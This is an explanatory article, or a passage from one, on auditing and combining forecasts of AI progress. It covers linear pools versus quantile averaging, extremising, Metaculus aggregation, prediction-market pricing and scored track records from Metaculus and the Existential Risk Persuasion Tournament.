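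The Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions. Its one hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Three of the misses came from the heads of AI companies. People rarely become famous for predicting modest progress, so a list of loud predictions will contain many that were too bold.

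Todd looked mainly at numerical forecasts, many of them from the LEAP panel, by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public and himself. Most of these people had expected slower progress than company leaders had. The two reviews nearly agree about the leaders. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and says that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The Ledger's hit-or-miss grading turns a delay of that kind into a failure. Suppose three people forecast a milestone in June 2025, and it arrives in June 2026:

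| Forecast | Hit or miss | Error, if the date was their best guess |
|---|---|---|
| "By December 2025" | Miss | 6 months too early |
| "By June 2029" | Hit | 3 years too late |
| "By June 2045" | Hit | 19 years too late |

The most accurate of the three people has the only miss, because grading claims of the form "by this date" can catch people who were too hasty but never people who were too slow. The size and direction of the errors alone would show that two of the three expected too little.

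Hit-or-miss grading also ignores the probabilities. Someone who gives 20% to each of five bold claims and gets one right is perfectly calibrated but has a hit rate of only one in five. The Ledger credits its one hit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made a bet on it with Paul Christiano. But it can be sensible to accept a bet at good odds on something you think is unlikely, so the hit doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected the medal.

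The wording of the test can also decide the result. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training for the job. The Ledger tested this by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and recorded a miss because their number had grown by 17%. The number of people in a job is weak evidence of how well AI can do it, though Hinton may well have been wrong about that too. Two language models check the Ledger's verdicts without seeing each other's answers, which may catch misread sources but can't correct for testing the wrong claim.

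The AI Forecast Ledger's list has also changed. Its 15 August issue had 12 predictions and its September issue had 11, with the same five settled in both. Removing an open prediction didn't change the score at the time, but it could change the final score.

The State of AI Report (2026) handles this better, since it never edits a prediction after publication and prints a reason for each grade. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% with half credit for partial hits and 67% with full credit. For the latest ten predictions, these figures are 20%, 45% and 70%. The report's team grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. The report also says that most of its predictions are of unlikely events, so even with accurate grading, readers can't tell whether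 48% is good without knowing how likely each event had seemed.

A survey with questions set in advance led to a third conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts were mostly close, except on one cybersecurity benchmark, where AI did 20 points better than expected. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Todd, who was more bullish than most of LEAP's panelists, had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. A reviewer could therefore find that people underestimated progress on this benchmark or that they forecast it accurately, depending on which group the reviewer picks.

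Public attention distorts the picture further. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, describe the "Forecaster's Dilemma", in which people look up old forecasts only after something dramatic happens. Suppose a commentator gives an AI breakthrough a 10% chance and expects five times as much attention if it happens as if it doesn't. If the attention multiplies a proper score, their best report is

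(5 × 0.10) / (5 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 36%.

Hoga and Lehmann also found strong evidence in Metaculus data that forecasters respond to the prospect of being scored sooner. Forecasts of events that could happen at any time therefore probably give early dates somewhat too much probability.

### What a fair audit fixes in advance

An auditor can prevent most of these problems by publishing the rules before the outcomes are known. For an audit of forecasts about AI in 2027, the rules might be:

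| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecasters | Everyone who joined a named panel by 1 January 2027, including those who later leave |
| Questions | All 40 AI questions the panel receives in January, with related ones sharing a weight |
| Forecast that counts | The one standing on 1 February 2027 |
| Unanswered questions | Filled with the panel's median on that date |
| Score | Brier score for yes-or-no questions and CRPS for quantities, rescaled to each question's range |
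| Comparison | The score for copying the panel's median |
| Grading date | 31 March 2028, using the figures each named source shows that day |
| Annulled questions | Listed with the score that each possible answer would have given |

Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in any forecast a panel member skips with the panel's median, so that nobody can beat the crowd on a question by skipping it. Members must forecast without seeing the median, or some will copy it.

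The grading date belongs on the list because it can change how large a forecast's error appears. In Epoch AI's review, the median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. The review first gave the actual result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

The list of forecasters has to be fixed before the results are known, because in a large enough group someone will look brilliant by chance. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market and found 437 clearly worse. If none of the other 90 had any real advantage, about two would still look better than the market by chance, and two did. They were the superforecasters' median and an AI system called Cassi. Dominus considers it fair to test these two separately because other people had named them weeks earlier. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human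 comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because of its high score on largely the same questions.

Public figures are harder to audit because they choose their own claims and rarely attach probabilities. An auditor could name 20 people and a set of sources, such as their interviews and posts during 2027, and record every dated claim about AI before any deadline passes. The list should include claims that AI won't manage something, because otherwise sceptics could never be scored as wrong. The auditor could then ask each person for a probability. For those who decline, the most informative result is how early or late each claim turned out to be. The auditor should list claims that are unresolved when the audit ends as open.

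## How are many forecasts combined, and what does that change?

Most published AI dates combine many people's forecasts, and the method of combining them can change the result by years. Suppose two people forecast the same milestone. Each gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, but one curve is centred on the middle of 2028 and the other on the middle of 2040. Each person is therefore about 95% sure that the milestone will arrive within two years of their central date.

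### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The linear pool averages the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at every date:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x),

where the weights w add up to 1. Averaging the densities gives the same result. With equal weights, the pool of these two forecasts has two peaks. It gives a 19% chance of arrival during 2028, 19% during 2040 and about one in 50 million during 2034. Its median is still the middle of 2034, because half the probability lies on each side. A reader who saw only the median would plan for a year that both forecasters had all but ruled out.

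The other common method averages the dates at which the forecasters reach each cumulative probability:

F⁻¹(u) = w₁F₁⁻¹(u) + w₂F₂⁻¹(u) + … + wₙFₙ⁻¹(u),

where F⁻¹(u) is the u quantile. The two medians average to the middle of 2034, and the two 25% quantiles, October 2027 and October 2039, average to October 2033. Doing this for every quantile gives a single bell curve around mid-2034, exactly as narrow as the original two. It gives 2034 a 38% chance.

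Lichtendahl and colleagues prove in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) that the two methods always have the same mean and that averaging quantiles gives the smaller variance. In a linear pool,

variance = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their means.

Here that is 1 + 36 = 37, a standard deviation of 6.1 years, against one year for the quantile average.

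Whether to average two forecasters' probabilities (the linear pool) or their dates depends on why they disagree. If one expects current methods to be enough and the other expects them to stall, one of them is probably right, and a date halfway between is unlikely. The linear pool keeps both possibilities. If they expect AI to develop in the same way but made different errors in estimating one growth rate, the truth could well lie between their dates, and averaging the dates is reasonable.

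### Multiplying densities and taking medians

A third method multiplies the forecasters' densities and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ.

Raising each forecast to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives a geometric mean if the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this a logarithmic pool. If every weight is 1, the result is a plain product. The product is right when the forecasters started from the same flat distribution and then each saw independent evidence, because the likelihoods of independent evidence multiply. If they all saw the same evidence, the product counts it once for each forecaster.

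| Method | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | Chance of arrival during 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | July 2028 | July 2034 | July 2040 | 0.000002% |
| Average of quantiles | October 2033 | July 2034 | March 2035 | 38% |
| Geometric mean of densities | October 2033 | July 2034 | March 2035 | 38% |
| Product of densities | January 2034 | July 2034 | December 2034 | 52% |

The geometric mean matches the quantile average here only because both forecasters have equally narrow curves. If the 2040 forecaster had a standard deviation of three years, the quantile average would still centre on mid-2034, but the geometric mean would centre on September 2029, because it gives more weight to the more certain forecaster. It also multiplies probabilities, so one forecaster can rule out a date for the whole group. If one person puts zero probability on everything after 2032, so does the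 combination.

Taking the median across forecasters limits any one person's influence. The organisers can take the median of everyone's cumulative probabilities at each date, or of their dates at each quantile. With an odd number of forecasters and smooth curves, both methods give the same answer. With two forecasters, the median is the average, so the first method gives the linear pool and the second gives the quantile average.

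If a third person, equally certain, expects mid-2030, the median across forecasters is exactly that person's curve, while the quantile average centres on March 2033. If the 2040 forecaster switched to 2100, the quantile average would move 20 years later, but the median would stay the same. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is also better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

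### How the combinations score

Three possible arrival dates show what is at stake in the choice between the linear pool and the quantile average:

| Milestone arrives | CRPS of linear pool, years | CRPS of quantile average, years | Log score of linear pool | Log score of quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 3.12 | 5.44 | −1.61 | −18.92 |
| Mid-2034 | 2.72 | 0.23 | −18.92 | −0.92 |
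| Mid-2040 | 3.12 | 5.44 | −1.61 | −18.92 |

The linear pool does better if either forecaster is right, and the quantile average does better if both are wrong in opposite directions.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives an exact formula for what a linear pool gains. For the CRPS, the Brier score and some related rules,

score of the pool = average score of its members − disagreement.

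The pool's CRPS is the forecasters' average score minus a term for their disagreement. Lower scores are better, so the pool beats that average whenever the forecasters disagree. With two equally weighted forecasters, the disagreement term is a quarter of ∫(F₁ − F₂)² dx, which doesn't depend on the outcome and here is 2.72 years. If the milestone arrives in mid-2028, the two forecasters score 0.23 and 11.44, an average of 5.84, and the pool scores 5.84 − 2.72 = 3.12.

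The log score doesn't follow this formula, but the pool can never trail the better of two forecasters by more than ln 2, or 0.69, because its density is at least half of the better forecaster's at every date. With 100 equally weighted forecasters, the limit is ln 100, or 4.6. Quantile averaging has no such limit, and for an outcome in mid-2028 it trails the better forecaster by 18.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

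Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events is miscalibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) studies the same problem for whole distributions.

Suppose a milestone's date is mid-2034, shifted earlier or later by two effects, one from chip supply and one from new algorithms. Each effect follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of four years. One forecaster knows the exact chip effect, and the other knows the exact algorithm effect. Each reports a curve with a standard deviation of four years, and both are perfectly calibrated.

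| | Standard deviation, years |
|---|---|
| Linear pool, typical | 4.9 |
| Quantile average | 4.0 |
| Actual error of the pool's mean | 2.8 |

The pool is too wide for two reasons. The forecasters' disagreement widens the distribution, and averaging their separate knowledge brings its centre closer to the truth. Krüger proves that the pool's average variance exceeds its average squared error by exactly twice the average disagreement. In this example, the variance is 24 and the squared error is 8, so the excess is 16, twice the disagreement of 8.

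Quantile averaging also produces a forecast that is too wide, though by less. Krüger shows that, under mild conditions, it fails to produce fully calibrated forecasts. The ideal combination here would add both forecasters' adjustments to mid-2034 instead of averaging them, giving the exact date. But nobody could know to do that without knowing how the forecasters' information is related.

The evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that the quantile average beat the linear pool on US professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth and inflation, even in cases where the pool was already overconfident. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reaches the opposite conclusion, using 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. Quantile averaging gave the narrowest distributions, but in 28 of the studies a test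 at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that they were statistically accurate. Two or three rejections would be expected if they were all accurate.

Forecasts of AGI resemble those expert studies more than forecasts of next year's inflation, because economists get frequent feedback from official figures and nobody has had feedback on an AGI date. If forecasters' own ranges are too narrow, averaging their quantiles keeps the combined range too narrow. A linear pool partly corrects this because disagreement between the forecasters widens the combined range. The proof that a linear pool is too wide assumes that its members are calibrated, but the 2028 and 2040 forecasters can't both be calibrated.

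### Pushing probabilities away from 50%

Extremising corrects a combined probability that is too cautious by moving it away from 50%. A common formula is

p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the combined probability and a is a number larger than 1. This raises the odds, p / (1 − p), to the power a.

Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and two forecasters each see a separate piece of evidence that points to the correct outcome 80% of the time. Each forecasts either 80% or 20% and is calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the milestone arrives in 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94% of cases, but their average is still 80%. Extremising that average with a = 2 gives the same 94%.

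If both forecasters had seen the same evidence, 80% would have been the correct combined forecast, and 94% would have been badly overconfident. The right value of *a* therefore depends on how much of their information the forecasters share. People who forecast AI read many of the same papers and blogs, which suggests a value close to 1.

Analysts can estimate the correction from past results if they have enough of them. They often use the formula

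ln(odds*) = c + a × ln(odds),

which is the extremising formula when c is zero. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that fitting this to AI forecasters' results improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It also reports that, among the winning AI forecasters in a late-2025 contest, the practice most strongly linked to success was capping forecasts before they got too close to 0% or 100%. So the best entrants combined forecasts and corrected them, but also limited how extreme they could be.

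The same idea can be applied to a whole distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan's "beta-transformed" pool passes every cumulative probability of a linear pool through a second curve fitted to past outcomes. For timelines, extremising is dangerous in the early tail. Setting a = 2, which squares the odds, turns a 10% chance of arrival by 2028 into 1.2%, so a planner worried about early arrival would lose most of the warning. There are almost no resolved AGI forecasts to show whether a should be 2, 1 or less than 1.

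### How Metaculus builds the Community Prediction

Metaculus uses only each person's latest forecast and gives recent ones more weight. It numbers the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives number n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median, meaning the probability with half the total weight on each side. On a date question, Metaculus averages everyone's curves using these weights, a method called a weighted linear pool. The published median is the date at which the pooled curve reaches 50%.

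The weights heavily favour recent forecasts. By July 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast when weakly general AI would arrive. If all their forecasts still stood, the newest 57 would have half the weight and the newest 180 would have 89%. The Community Prediction can therefore change with the news even if most people never return to the question, but a small part of the crowd mostly determines it. Metaculus leaves bots out by default.

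Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically if their owners don't renew them, by default after a tenth of the question's planned life. On a question due to stay open for 180 years, that would be 18 years, so keeping the crowd's forecast up to date depends almost entirely on the weights.

### Why a crowd beats most of its members

Metaculus says the Community Prediction beats most forecasters because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often. People's errors partly cancel unless the whole group errs in the same direction.

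Suppose 100 people each name a date for a milestone, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of six years. The standard deviation of the median's error is about 0.75 years, and the median is closer to the truth than about 92% of the people. If everyone also shares a mistaken assumption that makes their dates five years too late, the median is about five years off, however many people take part, and is closer to the truth than only about 55% of them.

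On a single yes-or-no question, a crowd's median forecast can beat at most about half of its members, because anyone who leaned further than the median towards the correct answer scores better. Over many questions, the median outscores more of them, because the people who beat it on one question are often on the wrong side of it on the next.

### The retired Metaculus Prediction

The older Metaculus Prediction was meant to improve on the crowd's forecast. It gave more weight to people with good records, adjusted for each person's habitual errors and pushed the result towards 0% or 100% (extremising). On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *exploring metaculus community predictions* reports average scores of 0.122 and 0.127 respectively over the lifetimes of all questions. Metaculus's own study found that extremising made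 overconfidence worse on AI questions. Metaculus retired this forecast in November 2024 but keeps its past predictions available.

A gain of 0.001 or 0.005 is small for such an elaborate system, but simple combinations are hard to beat. Krüger proves that equal weights are the best fixed weights for a linear pool if all members have the same expected score and every pair disagrees by the same expected amount. These conditions rarely hold exactly, but when records are short, organisers may do more harm by estimating unequal weights badly than by ignoring real differences in skill. The problem is worse for AGI, since available records are mostly for questions that resolve within months or a few years, and people who forecast those well may not be good at forecasting decades ahead.

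### How newcomers can move the AGI median

A combined forecast can change even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. If Bailey withdraws, the median drops to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts.

On date questions, a linear pool with two peaks can have a very unstable median. Suppose 55% of the weight is on the 2040 forecaster's curve and 45% is on the 2028 forecaster's. The pooled median is March 2039. If 10 percentage points of weight move from the later curve to the earlier one, the median moves to November 2029, while the quantile average moves by only 1.2 years.

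Metaculus's weights make such a shift easier. In a crowd of 1,800 with that 55–45 split, 20 newcomers who all expected 2028 would get about 21% of the weight. They would bring the median forward by nine and a half years, from March 2039 to September 2029, without any of the original 1,800 changing their forecasts. Real forecasts of AGI fill in the gap between 2028 and 2040, so the effect would be much smaller, though in the same direction. News about AI, such as a dramatic product launch, could cause this shift by attracting new forecasters who are already excited about AI.

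Metaculus's AGI forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In a 2022 survey, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of general AI, under Metaculus's definition, by 2048. In July 2026, the Metaculus crowd gave it a 25% chance by March 2028. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, so the gap also reflects four years of AI progress, and we can't tell from it how much the choice of forecasters matters.

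Metaculus could separate the two effects by publishing a second median for only the people who had active forecasts at both the start and the end of a period. If the main median moved by two years and the second by six months, changes in who was forecasting and how recently they had forecast would account for most of the movement in the main median.

### LEAP's pooled distributions

To pool LEAP's three-quantile forecasts, Murphy and colleagues first fit a curve to each expert's answers. They use a beta distribution, a flexible curve between two limits, when the answer has both a lowest and a highest possible value, as a percentage does. When it has only one limit, they use a gamma distribution. For each expert, they choose the curve that minimises

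(Q(0.25) − q₂₅)² + (Q(0.50) − q₅₀)² + (Q(0.75) − q₇₅)²,

where Q is the curve's quantile and q is the expert's answer. AI Impacts' fitting program compared probabilities at fixed dates, whereas this formula compares the answers themselves. The pooled distribution is then a linear pool of the fitted curves.

They split the pool's variance into two parts, using the formula from the 2028 and 2040 example. The average of the experts' own variances measures individual uncertainty, and the variance of their means measures disagreement. Across all questions with quantiles, individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. For the 2028 and 2040 forecasters, the figures would be 3% and 97%.

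The results for two questions show how many different "ranges" a panel can have:

| | Share of US work hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | Share of sales of newly approved drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the experts' medians | 18% | 25% |
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Median 25% quantile and median 75% quantile | 9% to 28% | 10% to 43% |
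| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | 8.4% to 53.8% |
| Variance from individual uncertainty | 53% | 48% |
| Variance from disagreement | 47% | 52% |

The range of 9% to 30% for work hours measures how much the experts' medians differed. A quarter of experts had medians of 9% or less, and a quarter had medians of 30% or more. If all of them had given the same median, this range would have had no width, even if each one had been very unsure. The range of 9% to 28% roughly measures how unsure a typical expert was and leaves out disagreement. Only the pooled range of 7.3% to 34.6% includes both, so it is the one to use for the chance of an outcome if one trusts every expert equally.

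The three ranges for work hours look similar because uncertainty and disagreement are about the same size. The pool's standard deviation of 22 percentage points combines about 16 points of individual uncertainty with 15 points of disagreement (the two add as squares). For the pair who expect 2028 and 2040, a typical person's middle range is 16 months wide, while the pooled middle range is 12 years wide. Reporting only the 16-month range would make AI's arrival look far more certain than the panel's views justify.

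The split depends partly on the fitted curves, because the experts weren't asked about the outer half of their distributions and variance is very sensitive to the tails. Murphy and colleagues warn that results in the tails may be less reliable, and note that the pool isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine the forecasts.

Disagreement can show that experts' ranges are too narrow even before the outcome is known. If y is the outcome, μᵢ is each expert's mean and μ is the average of those means, then

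average of (y − μᵢ)² = (y − μ)² + variance of the μᵢ.

The experts' average squared error can therefore never be smaller than the variance from disagreement. Across many questions, calibrated experts' squared errors should match their stated variances on average, so disagreement shouldn't exceed individual uncertainty. In LEAP overall it does so narrowly, with 51% of the variance coming from disagreement and 49% from individual uncertainty. On the drug question for 2030, the split is 59% to 41%, so the average squared error will be at least 1.4 times what the experts' own curves imply. Different tails could change these figures, but the figures don't support narrowing LEAP's pooled distributions.

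### Prediction markets as combination by trade

Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading, so participants don't have to submit a probability distribution. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to gain by buying at 40 cents, and buying raises the price.

If traders bet in the way that makes their money grow fastest in the long run, the price settles at a linear pool, the average of their probabilities weighted by how much money each one has. If two traders with equal money believe 80% and 20%, the price is 50 cents. If the event then happens, the first trader's money is multiplied by 1.6 and the second's by 0.4, so the first has 80% of the weight on the next question. The market gives more weight to traders who have been right, without anyone recording their scores, but also to traders who start with more money.

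The economist Robin Hanson designed a way to run a market even when few people want to trade. In Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, an automatic dealer always offers to buy or sell. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ ends up with a profit of

- b × (ln p₁ − ln p₀) if the event happens
- b × (ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't.

The number b sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trader's profit is b times the difference between the new price's log score and the old price's log score, so the market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast.

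Suppose b is $100, the price is 40% and a trader believes 60%. Moving the price to 60% earns $40.55 if the event happens and loses $40.55 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $8.11. Moving it to 80% gives an expected loss of $2.36. As with any proper scoring rule, the trader's expected profit is highest when the price is moved to what the trader believes. When several people trade in turn, the intermediate prices cancel out, and the dealer pays only for the improvement from the first price to the last. If the price starts at 50%, the dealer can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $69.

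*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes this rule as the theoretical foundation of real-money platforms such as Polymarket, though Polymarket now matches buyers with sellers instead of relying on such a dealer. The paper also cautions against judging forecasters by their trading profits, which depend on the timing and size of bets as well as on accuracy. It cites a trial in which six language models traded for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, another real-money market, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%.

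A market price can also leave out useful information. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system did worse than market prices on a set of heavily traded questions, but forecasts that combined the two did better than the prices alone.

### From contracts to a timeline

Contracts on the same event with successive deadlines imply a cumulative distribution. These prices are invented:

| Event happens by the end of | Price | Probability added since the previous deadline | Average density per year |
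|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15 cents | | |
| 2028 | 28 cents | 13% | 0.13 |
| 2030 | 48 cents | 20% | 0.10 |
| 2035 | 70 cents | 22% | 0.044 |

The median is about the middle of 2031, and the remaining 30% covers later dates and "never". A market on the year itself, such as Manifold's *AGI When?*, gives a distribution more directly.

A contract with a later deadline should never be cheaper than one with an earlier deadline. If the 2030 contract fell to 25 cents while the 2028 contract stayed at 28, someone could buy "yes" for 2030 at 25 cents and "no" for 2028 at 72 cents. The pair costs 97 cents and pays at least $1 no matter when or whether the event happens. But the 3-cent profit may not arrive until the end of 2030, and a savings account would pay more by then, so the prices could stay inconsistent for a long time.

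### What distorts long-dated AI prices

Money in a long contract can't earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a trader thinks an AI milestone has a 5% chance and could earn 4% a year on savings. If the platform pays no interest, buying "yes" is worthwhile only below a certain price, and buying "no" only when "yes" is above a much higher one:

| Years until the contract pays | Worth buying "yes" below | Worth buying "no" when "yes" is above |
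|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 3 | 4.4 cents | 15.5 cents |
| 10 | 3.4 cents | 35.8 cents |

Enthusiasts could push the price of a ten-year contract up to 30 cents, and it could stay there even if all the other traders thought the true chance was 5%. Those traders could have little reason to bet against the enthusiasts if their money would earn more in a savings account. Platforms can remove much of this distortion by paying interest on open positions.

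For advanced AI, the value of the payout may also depend on the outcome. Someone who thinks that AGI would make money half as useful to them, and who gives it a 40% chance, would be indifferent between "yes" and "no" at a price of

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 25%.

A fear that nobody would be around to collect has the same effect, while a belief that money would be especially valuable after AGI has the opposite effect.

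Thin trading is a further problem. With Hanson's rule and a b of $100, one person can raise a price from 30% to 40% for $15. If 30% was right, a trader who moves the price back can expect a profit of about $2, perhaps ten years later, so few people would bother. The number of traders and the amount of money in a market are therefore as important as its price. The best evidence for markets also comes from heavily traded questions with shorter horizons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a study in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, an American election market, beat most opinion polls taken more than 100 days before the vote.

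Traders also have to forecast how the platform will settle the contract. Suppose the judges would say "yes" 90% of the time if the milestone had arrived and 5% of the time if it hadn't. An event with a true chance of 30% should then trade at 30.5 cents, which is close to its true chance, but one with a true chance of 5% should trade at 9.25 cents, which is nearly double. Low prices on early AGI dates are the least trustworthy part of the curve, because loose criteria and tied-up money can both keep them too high.

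Someone who wants a timeline from a market should use contracts with near deadlines, heavy trading and exact criteria, and should read distant prices as rough ranges. For later dates, a linear pool of separately collected forecasts is probably better, because nobody has to lock up money for a decade. The pool's publishers should also show the individual curves, so that readers can tell a crowd that expects 2034 from one split between 2028 and 2040.

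## What have scored forecasts of AI progress shown?

By 2023, enough AI questions had resolved on Metaculus for the platform to check its combined forecasts. Metaculus scored 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about numbers or dates, averaging each score over the time the question was open. The baseline is a forecaster who knows nothing, and who says 50% to every yes-or-no question and spreads probability evenly over the range of every other question. Lower scores are better:

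| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS, with each range rescaled to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Community Prediction's score was 17% better than the baseline on yes-or-no questions and 44% better on questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on numbers and dates, but the comparison favors those forecasts. The CRPS averages Brier scores over every threshold in the range, including those near the ends, where even a flat forecast is nearly right. A very wide range also makes the flat forecast easier to beat, as it does with the Baseline score.

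### Is a flat forecast a fair opponent?

A critic called Metaculus's record on AI "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 from a subset of the questions. In its response, Metaculus argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) on a question with true probability p, which is higher, and therefore worse, than 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%.

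Metaculus simulated the 64 questions assuming that the Community Prediction gave the true probability for each one. Even then, the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. The data therefore can't rule out perfect calibration, but 64 questions are also too few to detect a good deal of miscalibration. If the scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would have a standard error of 0.025, and the lead over the baseline would be only 1.7 standard errors. The evidence from questions about numbers and dates is stronger. When Metaculus resampled those questions, the combined forecast did as badly as the flat one less than 0.1% of the time.

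Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a less favorable analysis the same year. It had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. When the questions closed, the Metaculus Prediction's log score relative to a flat forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A score of 0.70 means it typically gave the outcome 1.6 to 2 times the flat forecast's density, depending on the base of the logarithm. It beat the flat forecast on about 70% of the questions. Javier Prieto, who wrote the analysis, concluded that the Metaculus Prediction "narrowly beats chance", and said this was a personal view, not the foundation's.

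Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, replied that even a perfect forecast often loses to a flat one. The sum of two dice can take 11 values, so a flat forecast gives each value 9%. The true probabilities of 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 are lower than that, and the perfect forecast loses whenever one of them comes up, which is a third of the time. Its average lead in log score is just 0.13, and no forecaster could do better. A small lead over a flat forecast may therefore mean that the forecaster is poor or that the subject is hard to predict.

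Mühlbacher also objected to the comparison with the rest of Metaculus. Many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual there, so their final forecasts were made much further in advance. Both objections are sound, and they show why a track record should be judged against a tougher baseline, such as a continuation of the recent trend, rather than a flat forecast.

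Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress across the 69 questions. But forecasters had expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the measures other than benchmarks had little to do with AI. For example, one concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

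Mühlbacher asked how likely the benchmark bias was to show up again in a new set of questions. An analysis of 64 AI questions in 2021 had found weak signs of the opposite bias, which gave reason to suspect that the benchmark bias was a fluke.

### The 2022 tournament

Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was far into the upper tail of the forecasts. The professional forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, underestimated progress most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

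A larger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

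| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Yet superforecasters and domain experts had almost the same accuracy overall. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

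The equal scores and the large miss on AI are compatible because these four questions were only about a tenth of the total. On a log score, the experts' lead would be ln(21.4 / 9.3) on MATH, and their leads on all four questions would add up to 4.2. Superforecasters could cancel that by leading by 0.12 on each of the other 34 questions, which is roughly the difference between giving 90% and 80% to something that then happens.

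Climate technology was one area where superforecasters did better than domain experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, so the overall score doesn't describe any one group of experts. The AI questions are a better guide to whom to consult about AI, though four questions are little evidence.

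The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's forecast by about one standard deviation. Individual forecasters didn't beat either of two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median forecast didn't beat the trend rule either. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, so it could do well over 38 questions and still be useless for forecasting AI. The result for trend extrapolation is more of a challenge to the tournament's value, because anyone can extrapolate a trend without a months-long tournament.

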